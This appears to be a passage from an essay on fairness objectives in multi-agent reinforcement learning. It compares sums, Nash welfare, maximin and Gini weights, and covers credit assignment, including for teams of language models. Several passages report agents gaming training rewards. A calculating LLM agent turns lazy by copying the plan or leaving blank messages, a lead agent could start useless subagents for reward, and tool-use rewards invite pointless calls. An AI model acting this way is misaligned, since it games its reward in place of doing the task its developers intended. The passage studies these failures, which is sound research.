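This simplifies to ½ u(0) + ½ u(2) > u(1), so a 50% chance that both people die, and otherwise neither, must be better than exactly one certain death. Someone averse to catastrophes must prefer the one certain death. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) later distinguished between equity in the process that exposes people to risk and equity in the resulting deaths.

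*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out that Keeney's result assumes independent risks, which limits its relevance to real disasters. The paper extends the analysis to correlated risks and derives conditions under which more equity and more correlation together make a situation more catastrophic. Independence is also a poor assumption for AI agents that run copies of one model, since an input that makes one copy fail may make them all fail.

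*Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* reports that most people showed an aversion to catastrophe when asked to compare one certain but unidentified death with independent risks spread over the whole population. Fleurbaey regards this aversion as an illusion if the evaluation already includes everyone affected. People may be imagining further harm, such as a threat to future generations, that the count of deaths leaves out. A common risk also makes it least likely that anyone dies. In the example with 100 agents, the chance of at least one failure is 100% when one failure is certain, 63% when the risks are independent and 1% when all the agents share the same risk.

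Working agents often do more harm by failing together than by failing separately. If one warehouse robot breaks down, the others can take over its orders, but if all of them stop, so do deliveries. If the warehouse needs at least 90 of its 100 robots, independent failures will almost never stop it, but a common fault will stop it 1% of the time. A team reward for keeping the warehouse running reflects this difference, unlike a sum of the robots' separate scores.

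## Could a weighted sum do the same work?

A designer who wants a fair outcome could change the weights in the sum. Among policies A (10, 10, 1), B (6, 6, 6) and C (12, 4, 3), for example, a weight of 3 on the third agent was enough to put B first. There is little need for non-additive objectives if the right weights can always produce the outcome a designer wants. That is largely the case for a single controller that may act at random, but not for agents that act separately.

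### Why weights can pick out any efficient outcome

*Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) describes two jobs that compete for one machine. Suppose a controller tosses a biased coin at the start of an episode to decide which job gets the machine for the whole episode. Job 1 earns 8 if it gets the machine, and job 2 earns 2 if it does.

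| Chance that job 1 gets the machine | Expected returns | Sum | Product (Nash welfare) | Minimum | Weighted sum, weights 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (8, 0) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 50% | (4, 1) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 20% | (1.6, 1.6) | 3.2 | 2.56 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 0% | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The plain sum is highest when job 1 always gets the machine. Nash welfare is highest when both jobs have an equal chance of getting it, and maximin gives job 1 a 20% chance. Both of these fair outcomes also maximise a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on job 1 and 4 on job 2.

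The same is true of any problem with one controller. The controller can toss a coin at the start to choose between two joint policies, and the expected returns are then an average of the two policies' returns. The set of achievable expected returns is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. With finitely many states and actions, it is a polytope, a shape with flat sides whose corners are the returns of deterministic policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the best policy for any increasing objective can be a mixture of no more deterministic policies than there are returns to combine.

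Take an outcome v that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no achievable outcome is better for one agent without being worse for another. The outcomes that would be better than v for every agent also form a convex set, which doesn't overlap with the achievable set. Some flat surface through v, called a supporting hyperplane, therefore separates the two sets, and its slope gives one weight per agent. No weight can be negative, because the better outcomes include arbitrarily large gains for each agent, and a negative weight would put some of those on the achievable side. No achievable outcome lies beyond the surface, so none has a higher weighted sum than v.

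Some weights may be zero. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that if an agent's weight is zero, an outcome that lowers its return without helping anyone else can have the same weighted sum as v. But *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) proves that every Pareto-optimal point on a polytope maximizes a weighted sum whose weights are all positive, so a single controller in a finite environment can avoid these ties.

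### Negishi weights

Economists call weights of this kind Negishi weights. In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Negishi (1960) proved that a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of consumers' utilities. Each consumer's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from one more unit of income.

These weights can support a very unequal outcome. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a series of comments on economics papers, points out that if utility is the logarithm of wealth, each person's weight is their wealth. If one person has 9 units and another has 1, their weights are 9 and 1, and no other division of the 10 units gives a higher weighted sum. With equal weights, the sum would be highest at 5 units each. The existence of suitable weights therefore shows that an outcome isn't wasteful, but doesn't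 show whether it is fair.

### What the weights leave open

The right weights depend on the environment. If the group objective is smooth, they are the weights that multiply the agents' gradients in training, calculated at the best outcome. For Nash welfare, if the best outcome has returns of (4, 1), the weights are 1/4 and 1. To calculate the weights in advance, a designer would need to know the returns that training is supposed to find. Negishi had the same problem and solved it by looking for weights at which every consumer's spending matched their income.

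Small errors in the weights can have large effects. If job 1 turned out to earn 9 instead of 8, weights of 1 and 4 would always give it the machine. If it earned 7, they would always give job 2 the machine. Equal chances would maximise Nash welfare in both cases.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes methods for problems in which the weights are unknown during training. These methods compute a set of policies that includes a best one for every possible set of weights, and users choose among them later. This is useful when the weights are market prices that will soon be known. If the aim is fairness, somebody still has to decide which policy is fairest, and the standard they use is the real group objective.

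Even the correct weights may not single out the fair outcome. All four rows of the table have a weighted sum of 8, so a learner that maximises this sum could stop at (8, 0). The same problem arises whenever the fair outcome requires a mixture, because a mixture's weighted score is the average of its parts' scores and can at most equal the best of them.

Skalse and Abate (2024) apply a stricter test in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They ask when a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as an objective that combines several expected returns, and prove that it can only if the objective is equivalent to a weighted sum. They consider the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. In the machine example, Nash welfare gives the four policies scores between 0 and 4, while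 the weighted sum scores them all equally and so gives training no reason to move from one to another.

The convexity argument also applies only to expected returns. Tossing a coin for use of the machine for the whole episode and dividing machine time evenly within each episode both give expected returns of (4, 1). Every weighted sum therefore scores the two equally, but ex post maximin does not.

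Finally, some designers can't use random policies. Roijers and colleagues note that choosing a medical treatment by coin toss may be unethical. They also describe a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the site with both, even though no weights favour it. Weighted sums miss such options because a random mixture of other options would be better. In one example in *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026), none of five actions is worse than another in every respect, but random mixtures of other actions beat two of them. If mixing is impossible, one of those two could still be the fairest choice.

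### Agents without a shared coin

Agents that act separately can toss coins too, but they can't coordinate on the result unless they see the same coin. Suppose two agents each choose X, Y or Z without communicating. They earn (2, 1) if both choose X, (1, 2) if both choose Y, (1.45, 1.45) if both choose Z, and nothing if their choices differ.

| Joint policy | Expected returns | Sum | Product | Minimum |
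|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose X | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Both choose Y | (1, 2) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Both choose Z | (1.45, 1.45) | 2.9 | 2.10 | 1.45 |
| Each tosses a private coin between X and Y | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Both follow a shared coin between X and Y | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

Without a shared coin, Nash welfare and maximin both favour Z, but no weighted sum does. If agent 1 has weight w and agent 2 has weight 1 − w, X scores 1 + w and Y scores 2 − w. These scores add up to 3, so at least one of them is 1.5 or more, while Z always scores 1.45. The convexity argument fails because the agents can't reach the midpoint between (2, 1) and (1, 2). With private coins, they choose different options half the time and earn nothing when they do. A shared coin lets them reach the midpoint, which is better than Z for both agents, so Nash welfare and maximin no longer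 favour Z.

The same problem affects constraints. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two agents share a reward of 3 if both choose action 1, 4 if both choose action 2, and 2 otherwise. For safety, they may both choose action 2 at most half the time. A common method subtracts a penalty whenever both choose action 2 and adjusts its size during training. By flipping a shared coin, the agents could average 3.5 and stay within the limit. If each agent randomizes separately, they can average at most about 3.09 within the limit, but no penalty size leads them to do so. At a penalty of 1, always choosing action 1, which earns only 3, ties with always choosing action 2, which breaks the safety limit.

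Independent agents can lose far more than this. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives an example with two memoryless agents, where the advantage of a shared random signal grows without limit as the payoffs increase. Researchers still sometimes assume convexity for convenience, as *Provably Efficient Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) openly does.

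Supplying a shared coin can be easy. In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023), the agents receive the same string of random bits before the game starts and then act separately. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) shows that a public random signal is enough to correlate agents' actions even if they exchange no messages or observations. A company that runs all the agents on its own servers could supply such a signal at almost no cost. But *Dicey Games* (2026) argues that universal access to shared randomness is rarely realistic in distributed systems. Delivery robots from rival companies, for example, might have no common signal that they all trust.

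### Adjusting the weights during training

If a designer doesn't know the right weights beforehand, an algorithm can search for them while the agents learn. In the machine example, let job 1 have weight w and job 2 have weight 1 − w. The controller's best weighted score is then the larger of 8w and 2(1 − w). This is lowest at w = 0.2, where it equals 1.6, the best minimum return in the table. Convexity guarantees this match for a single controller, so an algorithm can solve a maximin problem by finding the weights that minimize the best weighted score.

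*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) turns this into a learning method. The algorithm trains a policy under the current weights and several copies under slightly different weights. It compares their scores to estimate which change would lower the best score, adjusts the weights in that direction and repeats. In the machine example, if w is above 0.2, job 1 gets the machine and job 2's weight rises, and if w is below 0.2, the opposite happens. Over many rounds the jobs' shares average out at 20% and 80%, but the policy in any one round may give the machine entirely to one job. The designer therefore has to keep the mixture of policies or use a learning method that preserves some randomness, as this one does.

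*Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) applies a similar idea to one policy that must learn several tasks. It adds a penalty for moving the weights far from their equal starting values.

The best weights for learning can also differ from the weights in the goal. *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games* (2026) studies repeated games in which a player's weights affect its actions, and the other players respond to those actions. The player may therefore do better on its own fixed goal if it learns with different weights for a while.

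Every step of these methods maximises a weighted sum. But in the maximin method, the rule for changing the weights comes from the fair objective, so anyone who defends sums by using this method has already accepted a non-additive goal. With one controller and a known environment, there is no need to search for weights. Ju and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Each agent's expected return is a linear function of these frequencies, so standard convex optimisation methods can maximise alpha-fairness or maximin directly.

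Adjusting the weights during training doesn't replace a shared coin either. In the matching game, the agents would choose X while agent 1 had more weight and Y while agent 2 did. Their returns could average (1.5, 1.5) over training, but they would end up choosing only X or only Y. To keep that average, they could save their policies from every round and use shared random bits to pick a round to replay, as *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* suggests for its own algorithm.

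### When the agents are interchangeable

In some problems, equal weights are enough. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) studies a central controller that manages a platform and its participants, such as a taxi company and its drivers. The participants compete for limited resources, such as ride requests, but otherwise each one's situation changes independently of the others', given what the platform does. The controller maximises the platform's expected return plus a multiple of a fairness score for the participants' expected returns.

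The fairness score must be concave, must never fall when participants gain, and must not change when participants swap returns. When all participants receive the same return, the score must equal that return. Maximin meets these conditions, and so does a generalized Gini objective whose weights sum to 1. Alpha-fairness meets them once the designer converts it into an equally distributed equivalent.

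The theorem also requires three kinds of symmetry:

- All participants have the same possible states and actions, the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving between states.
- Swapping participants doesn't change the probability of any starting situation.
- The platform's rewards and later states depend on what the participants do, but not on which participant does it.

Under these conditions, Tu and colleagues prove that the controller can replace the fairness score with the participants' average return. Suppose a policy gives three drivers expected returns of (10, 10, 1). If the controller assigns the three roles at random, each driver expects 7, and the platform's return stays the same. The fairness score can't fall, because it is concave and doesn't depend on which driver gets which return. A Gini objective with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, for example, rises from 5.5 to 7.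 Assigning roles at random therefore turns any policy into an even-handed one that is at least as fair and whose fairness score equals the average return. To find the fairest policy, the controller only needs to find the even-handed policy with the best combination of platform return and average return.

The policy has to be even-handed because maximising the average alone could lead to a policy that always gives the same driver the worst role. That produces the same average as assigning the roles at random.

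*Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) had studied the generalized Gini case without a separate platform. In both settings, symmetry can greatly reduce computation, because the controller can track how many participants are in each state rather than which ones. With 100 machines that can each be in one of three states of wear, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to assign states to individual machines, but only 5,151 possible sets of counts.

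The theorem doesn't apply to the two jobs that earn 8 and 2, because they aren't identical. It also covers only expected returns, so in every episode some driver may still end with 1 while the others have 10.

Assigning roles at random could be useful outside taxi companies. If three identical agents in Cleanup drew lots before each episode to decide who cleans, policy A would give each of them an expected return of 7. But they would all have to see the result of the same draw. If each agent chose its role privately, all three might stay in the orchard, and no apples would grow.

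## Does the sum fail as a goal or as a training signal?

A designer chooses a group objective, which ranks joint policies, and a reward for each agent to learn from. These choices are easy to confuse. Even if the objective is the highest total across agents, the agents may reach a higher total when each learns from a reward other than the total.

If a joint policy maximises the sum of returns, no other joint policy available to the same agents has a higher sum. So if agents trained on Nash welfare collect more apples in total than agents trained on the sum, training on the sum didn't find the policy that maximises it. The sum was a poor training signal, but this result isn't evidence against using it as a goal.

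An experiment can be evidence against the sum as a goal only if the sum and other objectives rank the trained policies differently. They did in Mohamed and colleagues' three-agent Cleanup experiment. The sum ranks the policy trained with shared rewards higher, while Nash welfare and maximin rank the inequity-averse policy higher, under which every agent got some apples. Better training might find a policy that improves on both, but a designer who has only these two must choose which goal to use.

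### Three times as many apples

Xu and colleagues reported the most striking result in favour of a fair objective in the paper that introduced their method for Nash welfare. They trained seven agents in Cleanup, once on the sum and once on Nash welfare, using versions of the same PPO-based algorithm. By the end of training, the Nash welfare group collected about 120 apples per episode, in roughly equal shares. The group trained on the sum levelled off near 40. Only two of its agents harvested, while the other five cleaned or did nothing, and its Gini coefficient was close to 0.8. An equal split between the two harvesters would have given 0.71, so one of them probably took around four fifths of the apples.

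The first group scores higher on both objectives, since it collected more apples and shared them more evenly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one goal to the other. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to how the agents learn. Under the sum, an agent's reward varies with the harvests of six others, whatever the agent does, so it struggles to learn which of its own actions helped. Training on Nash welfare makes the successful harvesters' rewards count for less in everyone else's updates.

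Xu and colleagues also trained their agents only briefly, for 300,000 steps in episodes of 100 steps, or about 3,000 episodes. Guo and colleagues trained for 300 million steps in episodes of 1,000 in SocialJax, the suite that supplied Xu and colleagues' version of Cleanup. Short episodes also leave less waste to clean. New waste appears only after the first 50 steps, and then with probability one half per step, so an average of 25 pieces appear in an episode of 100 steps and 475 in an episode of 1,000. Xu and colleagues kept the episodes short to study the effect of starting positions, and they acknowledge that seven agents were too few to make apples scarce.

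Another result in the same paper suggests that the problem isn't specific to sums. Xu and colleagues varied the weight w that each agent put on the logarithms of the others' returns. At w = 1, every agent maximises the Nash welfare of the whole group. But the agents collected the most apples at w = 0.7, and the w = 1 group had the lowest total and the least equality. Agents trained directly on Nash welfare therefore did worse on the outcomes it is meant to promote than agents trained on a more selfish objective. Anyone who rejects the sum as a goal because training on it directly gives poor results would have to reject Nash welfare for the same reason.

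### A stronger learner for the sum

Xu and colleagues suggested repeating the comparison with newer algorithms for the sum, and they did so in their later study of alpha-fairness. They trained some groups of agents on the sum and others on alpha-fairness with a curvature c of 0.5, 1 or 1.5. The agents updated one after another, and each episode lasted 500 steps.

The large gap in apples disappeared. Xu and colleagues call the advantage of their fair algorithms in Cleanup "minimal", and in Harvest it was slight. They changed both the algorithm and the episode length, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Their plots show the range of results within a moving window of training, not the spread between independent runs, so small differences mean little. But the sum clearly did much better than the first paper suggested.

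The fair algorithms still produced a more equal division, and higher curvature generally meant more equality. When two policies have almost the same total, the sum hardly distinguishes between them, so a designer who wants the more equal one needs to include another criterion in the goal. In these two games, doing so would have reduced the total number of apples only slightly, if at all.

### How much of the total should each agent receive?

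In the SocialJax experiments, Guo and colleagues used reward exchange to test training signals between selfishness and the full total. They describe each setting by the ratio of what an agent gains from another agent's apple to what it gains from its own, which is the weight w. Training is selfish at w = 0, and every agent receives the total at w = 1. With seven agents, w = 0.5 means that each agent keeps a quarter of its own reward.

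A simple model shows why an intermediate weight might work best. Suppose each agent's reward varies independently between episodes, with a standard deviation of 1, for reasons unrelated to what agent 1 does. Harvesting better would raise agent 1's own reward by one unit, and cleaning better would raise the others' combined reward by one unit. Agent 1 learns from its own reward plus w times the others' combined reward, and the noise in this sum has a standard deviation of √(1 + 6w²). Dividing each benefit by this number shows how clearly it stands out from the noise. The last column gives the returns that Guo and colleagues measured in Cleanup.

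| Weight w | Clarity of harvesting benefit | Clarity of cleaning benefit | Return in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 1,260 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 1,780 |
| 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 1,310 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 970 |

Moving from w = 1 to w = 0.5 makes the benefit of harvesting much easier to detect and the benefit of cleaning only slightly harder. The model is only a rough guide, because real rewards aren't independent and good algorithms filter out some of the noise, but it fits how the agents behaved. Agents trained at w = 0.5 collected nearly twice as many apples as agents trained on the total while cleaning about as many river tiles (107 against 110), so their advantage seems to have come from harvesting better.

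Training with social value orientation also beat training on the total in Cleanup. Agents with a fully altruistic target angle of 90° reached a return of 1,411, while agents that aimed for equal shares, at 45°, reached 51. But reward exchange, which is additive, did even better. So even if the total is hard to learn from, the remedy doesn't have to be a non-additive reward.

Cleanup also appears to be an unusually bad game for shared rewards. Training on the total gave the highest return in five of the nine SocialJax games. In the other four, the best alternative was ahead by 2%, 4%, 15% and, in Cleanup, 84%. Researchers who test only in Cleanup will therefore tend to overestimate how badly agents learn from a total.

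In Gift Refinement, the return was 505 when agents learned from the total but only 342 at w = 0.75. Agents collect tokens and can either consume them for 1 each or give them away, which triples their number. A token can be given away twice, so it can eventually be worth 9. Because each gift triples a token, the giver gains whenever w is more than 1/3. At 0.75, giving would have clearly increased the reward that agents learned from. This suggests that they had trouble learning to give, whereas Guo and colleagues suspect a strong incentive to free-ride.

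### Lazy agents

Researchers call an agent lazy if it contributes little to a team whose reward it shares. Laziness can look like free-riding in a social dilemma, where a selfish agent gains by leaving the work to others. But a lazy agent that receives the team's total reward would raise its own reward by contributing, and may not have learned how.

Suppose one agent harvests 10 apples per episode and a second is a beginner. When the beginner tries to help, it picks 1 apple but gets in the way, so the first agent picks 2 fewer. The total falls from 10 to 9, so training on the total teaches the beginner to stand still. With practice, the two could have harvested 8 each, for a total of 16. If each agent learned from its own harvest, the beginner would have kept trying, because its first attempts got it 1 apple instead of 0.

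A designer can deal with this without giving up the total as a goal, by giving each agent a better estimate of its own contribution. Suppose a team has two harvesters and a cleaner, and that it would collect the following totals if some of them were missing:

| Agents at work | Total apples |
|---|---|
| Harvesters only | 0 |
| Cleaner only | 1 |
| Cleaner and one harvester | 15 |
| All three | 21 |

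A difference reward is the team's total minus what the total would have been without the agent. Here the cleaner receives 21 − 0 = 21 and each harvester receives 21 − 15 = 6. The total without an agent doesn't depend on how that agent behaves, so any change in its behaviour changes its difference reward by exactly as much as it changes the team's total. The goal therefore stays the same. The subtraction also removes much of the variation that comes from the other agents.

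The difference rewards add up to 33, more than the 21 apples collected. Shapley credit, which comes from cooperative game theory, divides the total exactly. Each agent's credit is the average amount it adds when it joins the team, taken over every possible joining order. The cleaner is equally likely to join first, second or third, and adds 1, 15 or 21, so its credit is 12.33. Each harvester gets 4.33, for a total of 21.

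Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose Shapley credit for teams of language models, such as a planner, an agent that queries a database and an analyst. To estimate what the team would do without one agent, the method replays the conversation up to that agent's first message, then replaces its messages with a baseline, such as no output, while the others write new ones. An agent's credit is negative if the team tends to do worse with it. The proposal is theoretical, and the computation needed for exact credit grows quickly with team size, since three agents can form 8 groups (counting the empty one) and seven can form 128.

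Another, less obvious weakness of Shapley credit as a training signal is that an agent trying to raise its own credit can lower the team's total, even though the credits always add up to that total. Suppose the cleaner could switch to a routine that yields 8 apples when it works alone, still 15 with one harvester, but only 20 with the full team. Its Shapley credit would rise from 12.33 to 14.33 although the team would lose an apple, whereas its difference reward would fall from 21 to 20.

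Neither kind of credit changes who gets the apples. If the returns are (10, 10, 1), the cleaner eats one apple however much training credit it receives. Better credit can help agents find the highest total, but any objection to how they divide that total still applies.

### Splitting up the value of a joint action

Value decomposition works on the agents' estimates of future reward. Value-decomposition networks (VDN) give each agent a score Qᵢ for each action it could take, and train the scores so that their sum predicts the team's reward:

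Q = Q₁ + … + Qₙ

Each agent then chooses its highest-scoring action. Because the scores are added, these separate choices together maximise the predicted team reward. A central controller would make the same choices, but the agents don't need to communicate when they act.

The sum can't represent every task. Suppose two robots earn 1 if both lift a box and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations of actions are equally common, the best additive fit predicts 0.75 when both lift, 0.25 when one lifts and −0.25 when neither does. QMIX, a later method, replaces the addition with a small neural network whose output never falls when any agent's score rises. It can represent the lifting task exactly, for example by taking the smaller of the two scores. Each agent can still choose its own best action.

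QMIX therefore combines scores non-additively, but it doesn't change the goal. If the team reward is a sum of the agents' rewards, QMIX learns to maximise that sum. It also doesn't solve every coordination problem. In the earlier three-action game, one agent's best action depends on what the other does. Neither VDN nor QMIX can represent those payoffs exactly, because both rank an agent's actions the same way whatever the other agent does.

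These methods also don't guarantee better learning. Guo and colleagues found that VDN beat selfish training in several games, but its agents cleaned only about 14 river tiles in Cleanup, compared with 110 for agents trained directly on the total. They blame the additive decomposition for VDN's weakness in the harder games. MAPPO, which trains on the shared reward with a central critic, cleaned 134 tiles in Cleanup but did worse than separate learners on the total in Gift Refinement and in one version of Harvest.

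### Teams of language models

Lazy agents also appear when language models work together. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines ReMA, a system in which one agent plans and checks the work while another does the calculations. Both are the same model with different instructions. They take turns, and every turn gets the same credit for whether the final answer is right. The researchers measured an agent's influence by hiding one of its messages and seeing how much this changed the model's predictions for the next message. As training went on, the calculating agent's influence fell towards zero. It often copied or summarised the plan, or left its message blank.

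The team's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4% after training. Training raised its average across seven tests from 50.2% to 52.0%, but a single model trained alone reached 55.1%. The team has only one score, the correctness of its answer, so there are no separate returns to add, and this failure isn't evidence about adding returns across agents.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each conversation's update by its number of turns. If one conversation reaches the right answer in two turns and another in six, each turn of the shorter one can receive three times the reinforcement. Conversations with a lazy agent tend to be shorter, so training favours them. Zhang and colleagues say that short conversations are also penalised less when the answer is wrong, but the same arithmetic implies that they should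 be penalised more. The explanation therefore works best for problems that the team often solves.

The improved method removes the division, gives extra credit to influential messages and lets the calculating agent discard its earlier work and start again. It raised MATH500 accuracy to 78.6% and the seven-test average to 58.4%. On one test of competition problems, accuracy was 62.5% with the full method, 55.0% with the division kept and 52.5% without the credit for influence. This credit could reward messages that are influential but unhelpful, but here it helped the team reach its original goal.

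Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, use a form of difference reward. A model called the Thinker writes out reasoning, and another called the Solver gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's result minus the Solver's result when it works alone. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets 1 for turning a failure into a success, 0 for making no difference and −1 for misleading a Solver that would have been right. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the Solver's solo result leaves the expected direction of training unchanged, because that result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. Whether the subtraction also reduces noise depends on how well the solo result predicts the team's result.

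With four different base models, counterfactual credit raised MATH500 accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward. Results elsewhere were mixed. On a test of 40 competition problems, one model gained 10 points and another lost 12.5, changes of only four and five problems. With another training algorithm, one model's MATH500 accuracy fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. The comparison also favours counterfactual credit, because that method uses extra attempts and checks that the shared reward doesn't need.

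Developers can also reward the way a team organises its work. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, sorts the rewards in use into eight families. They include a shared reward for the team's result, separate rewards for agents or roles, rewards for successful tool use, and rewards for how well a lead agent delegates. Each family can fail differently. For example, a shared reward lets agents free-ride, while a reward for tool use can lead them to make pointless calls. Many systems combine several families, but Zhang found none that adjusts their weights automatically.

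The clearest published industrial example is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in which a lead agent can direct up to 100 others. The lead agent's reward is

task result + λ₁ × (speed gained by working in parallel) + λ₂ × (assigned agents finishing their work).

The formula adds different measures of one team's performance, not the returns of separate agents. Moonshot reduces both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. At first, the extra terms encourage the lead agent to try dividing up the work. If those terms stayed, it could earn reward by starting agents that do nothing useful. The training signal therefore differs from the goal early on but matches it by the end, when only the task result counts.

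Much less is public about other companies' training. According to Zhang's survey, which covers work up to May 2026, OpenAI's material on Codex and Anthropic's on Claude Code describe agents working in parallel but do not disclose whether the companies use reinforcement learning to train them to coordinate. Academic results may not be a good guide to such systems, because most of the academic methods in the survey train on tasks with about a hundred decisions or fewer, while Kimi's agents can take thousands of steps. It is much harder to tell which decisions helped when a single result has to guide so many of them.

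## Whose interests do the returns measure, and in what units?

Equality between agents matters for its own sake only if someone is better off when an agent's return rises, which is why it didn't matter in the search for the lost hiker. A company that owns every robot in a warehouse may still want to spread the work, because an overused robot wears out sooner. But wear is a cost to the company, so the designer can subtract it from the team reward and maximise the result without considering equality between robots. Nobody eats the apples in Cleanup either, so an unequal harvest is unfair only if the agents stand for people.

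Sometimes each agent's return measures a different person's interests, as when each agent bargains on behalf of a different person. In other cases, a group of agents serves the public. Zimmer and colleagues therefore define fairness over users, such as the drivers who wait at traffic lights or the sites that patrol robots protect. A user can be one person or a group.

Equality between agents can differ from equality between users. Suppose two robots together make 20 deliveries a day, and the first serves two households while the second serves eight. If each robot makes 10 deliveries, the first robot's households get 5 each and the second's get 1.25 each. To give every household 2 deliveries, the first robot has to make 4 and the second 16.

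Zimmer and colleagues also assume that each user's return depends on only one agent. This doesn't hold for a driver who passes through three junctions, and they leave such cases to future work.

### Dollars and cents

Even when returns stand for people's interests, they may not be in the same units. Suppose policy F saves user 1 $10 and user 2 $3, while policy G saves each of them $4. An engineer then records user 2's savings in cents, which multiplies user 2's returns by 100 but changes nothing for either user.

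| Group objective | Both users in dollars | User 2 in cents |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | F (13 to 8) | G (404 to 310) |
| Maximin | G (4 to 3) | F (10 to 4) |
| Rank weights 2/3 and 1/3 | F (5.33 to 4) | G (136 to 106.67) |
| Nash welfare | F (30 to 16) | F (3,000 to 1,600) |

The sum and the rank weights switch to G because user 2's extra 100 cents now outweighs user 1's loss of 6 dollars. Maximin switches to F because user 1 now looks worse off than user 2 under both policies. Nash welfare still favours F, since the change multiplies both policies' products by 100. Other versions of alpha-fairness can change their choice when one user's units change. With a curvature of 0.5, the change to cents multiplies user 2's term by 10, and with a curvature of 2 it divides the term by 100.

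Nash welfare depends instead on where zero is set. In the earlier one-off game, adding 2 to every payoff changed which outcome maximized it. A designer who uses Nash welfare therefore needs a meaningful zero, such as what each user would have without the service.

Nash welfare also requires positive returns. Because it multiplies them, losses of 2 and 3 score 6, while gains of 1 for both users score only 1. And if every policy gives at least one user a return of 0, every policy scores 0, so Nash welfare can't be used to compare how well the policies serve the other users.

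### What a designer must be able to compare

Amartya Sen developed a general way to study this problem in 1970. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, the designer decides which changes to the numbers leave the underlying facts the same, then requires the group's ranking to stay the same under all those changes. A designer who can compare levels can tell whether user 1 is better off than user 2, while comparing gains shows whether user 1 would gain more from a change than user 2 would lose.

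| Group objective | What the designer must compare between users | Changes that never affect the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Gains and losses | Adding a different constant to each user's returns, or multiplying everyone's returns by the same positive number |
| Maximin and leximin | Levels | Applying the same increasing function to everyone's returns |
| Rank weights | Levels, gains and losses | Adding the same constant to everyone's returns, or multiplying them all by the same positive number |
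| Nash welfare | Percentage gains and losses, measured from a fixed zero | Multiplying each user's returns by a different positive number |

d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, show that this information can almost determine the objective. They assume the Pareto principle, equal treatment of individuals, and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ranking of two options depends only on what individuals get from those two. If the designer can compare gains but not levels, the only possible objective is the sum. If the designer can compare levels but not gains, and ignores bystanders, the objective has to be leximin or its opposite, which gives priority to the best-off.

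Leximin is so extreme because a designer who can't compare the sizes of people's gains and losses has no basis for a compromise. When two people's interests conflict and one of them is worse off under both options, the designer can't weigh a small gain to that person against a large loss to the other. The designer's rule must therefore always favor the worse-off person or always favor the better-off one.

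If the designer can't compare welfare between people at all, Arrow's theorem applies. Under the Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives, the group's ranking must always follow the preferences of one person, a dictator. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that a common zero doesn't prevent this result if its position is arbitrary and each person's units can vary. Nash welfare avoids the result only because its zero is fixed.

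They also doubt that a designer could compare people's levels but not their gains, or the reverse. A designer who can compare both can also use rank weights, and the choice of objective is again about values.

### Four axioms for Nash welfare

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, propose four axioms for a controller that serves several people with different rewards:

- **Pareto optimality:** the score satisfies the full Pareto principle.
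- **Anonymity:** exchanging the people's reward functions doesn't change the score.
- **Continuity:** if one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two has the same score as it does.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality:** the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each person's returns under them.

They prove that Nash welfare is the only objective that satisfies all four axioms, apart from rescalings that leave its ranking unchanged. Maximin violates Pareto optimality and the ratio axiom. Generalized Gini objectives and the plain sum violate only the ratio axiom.

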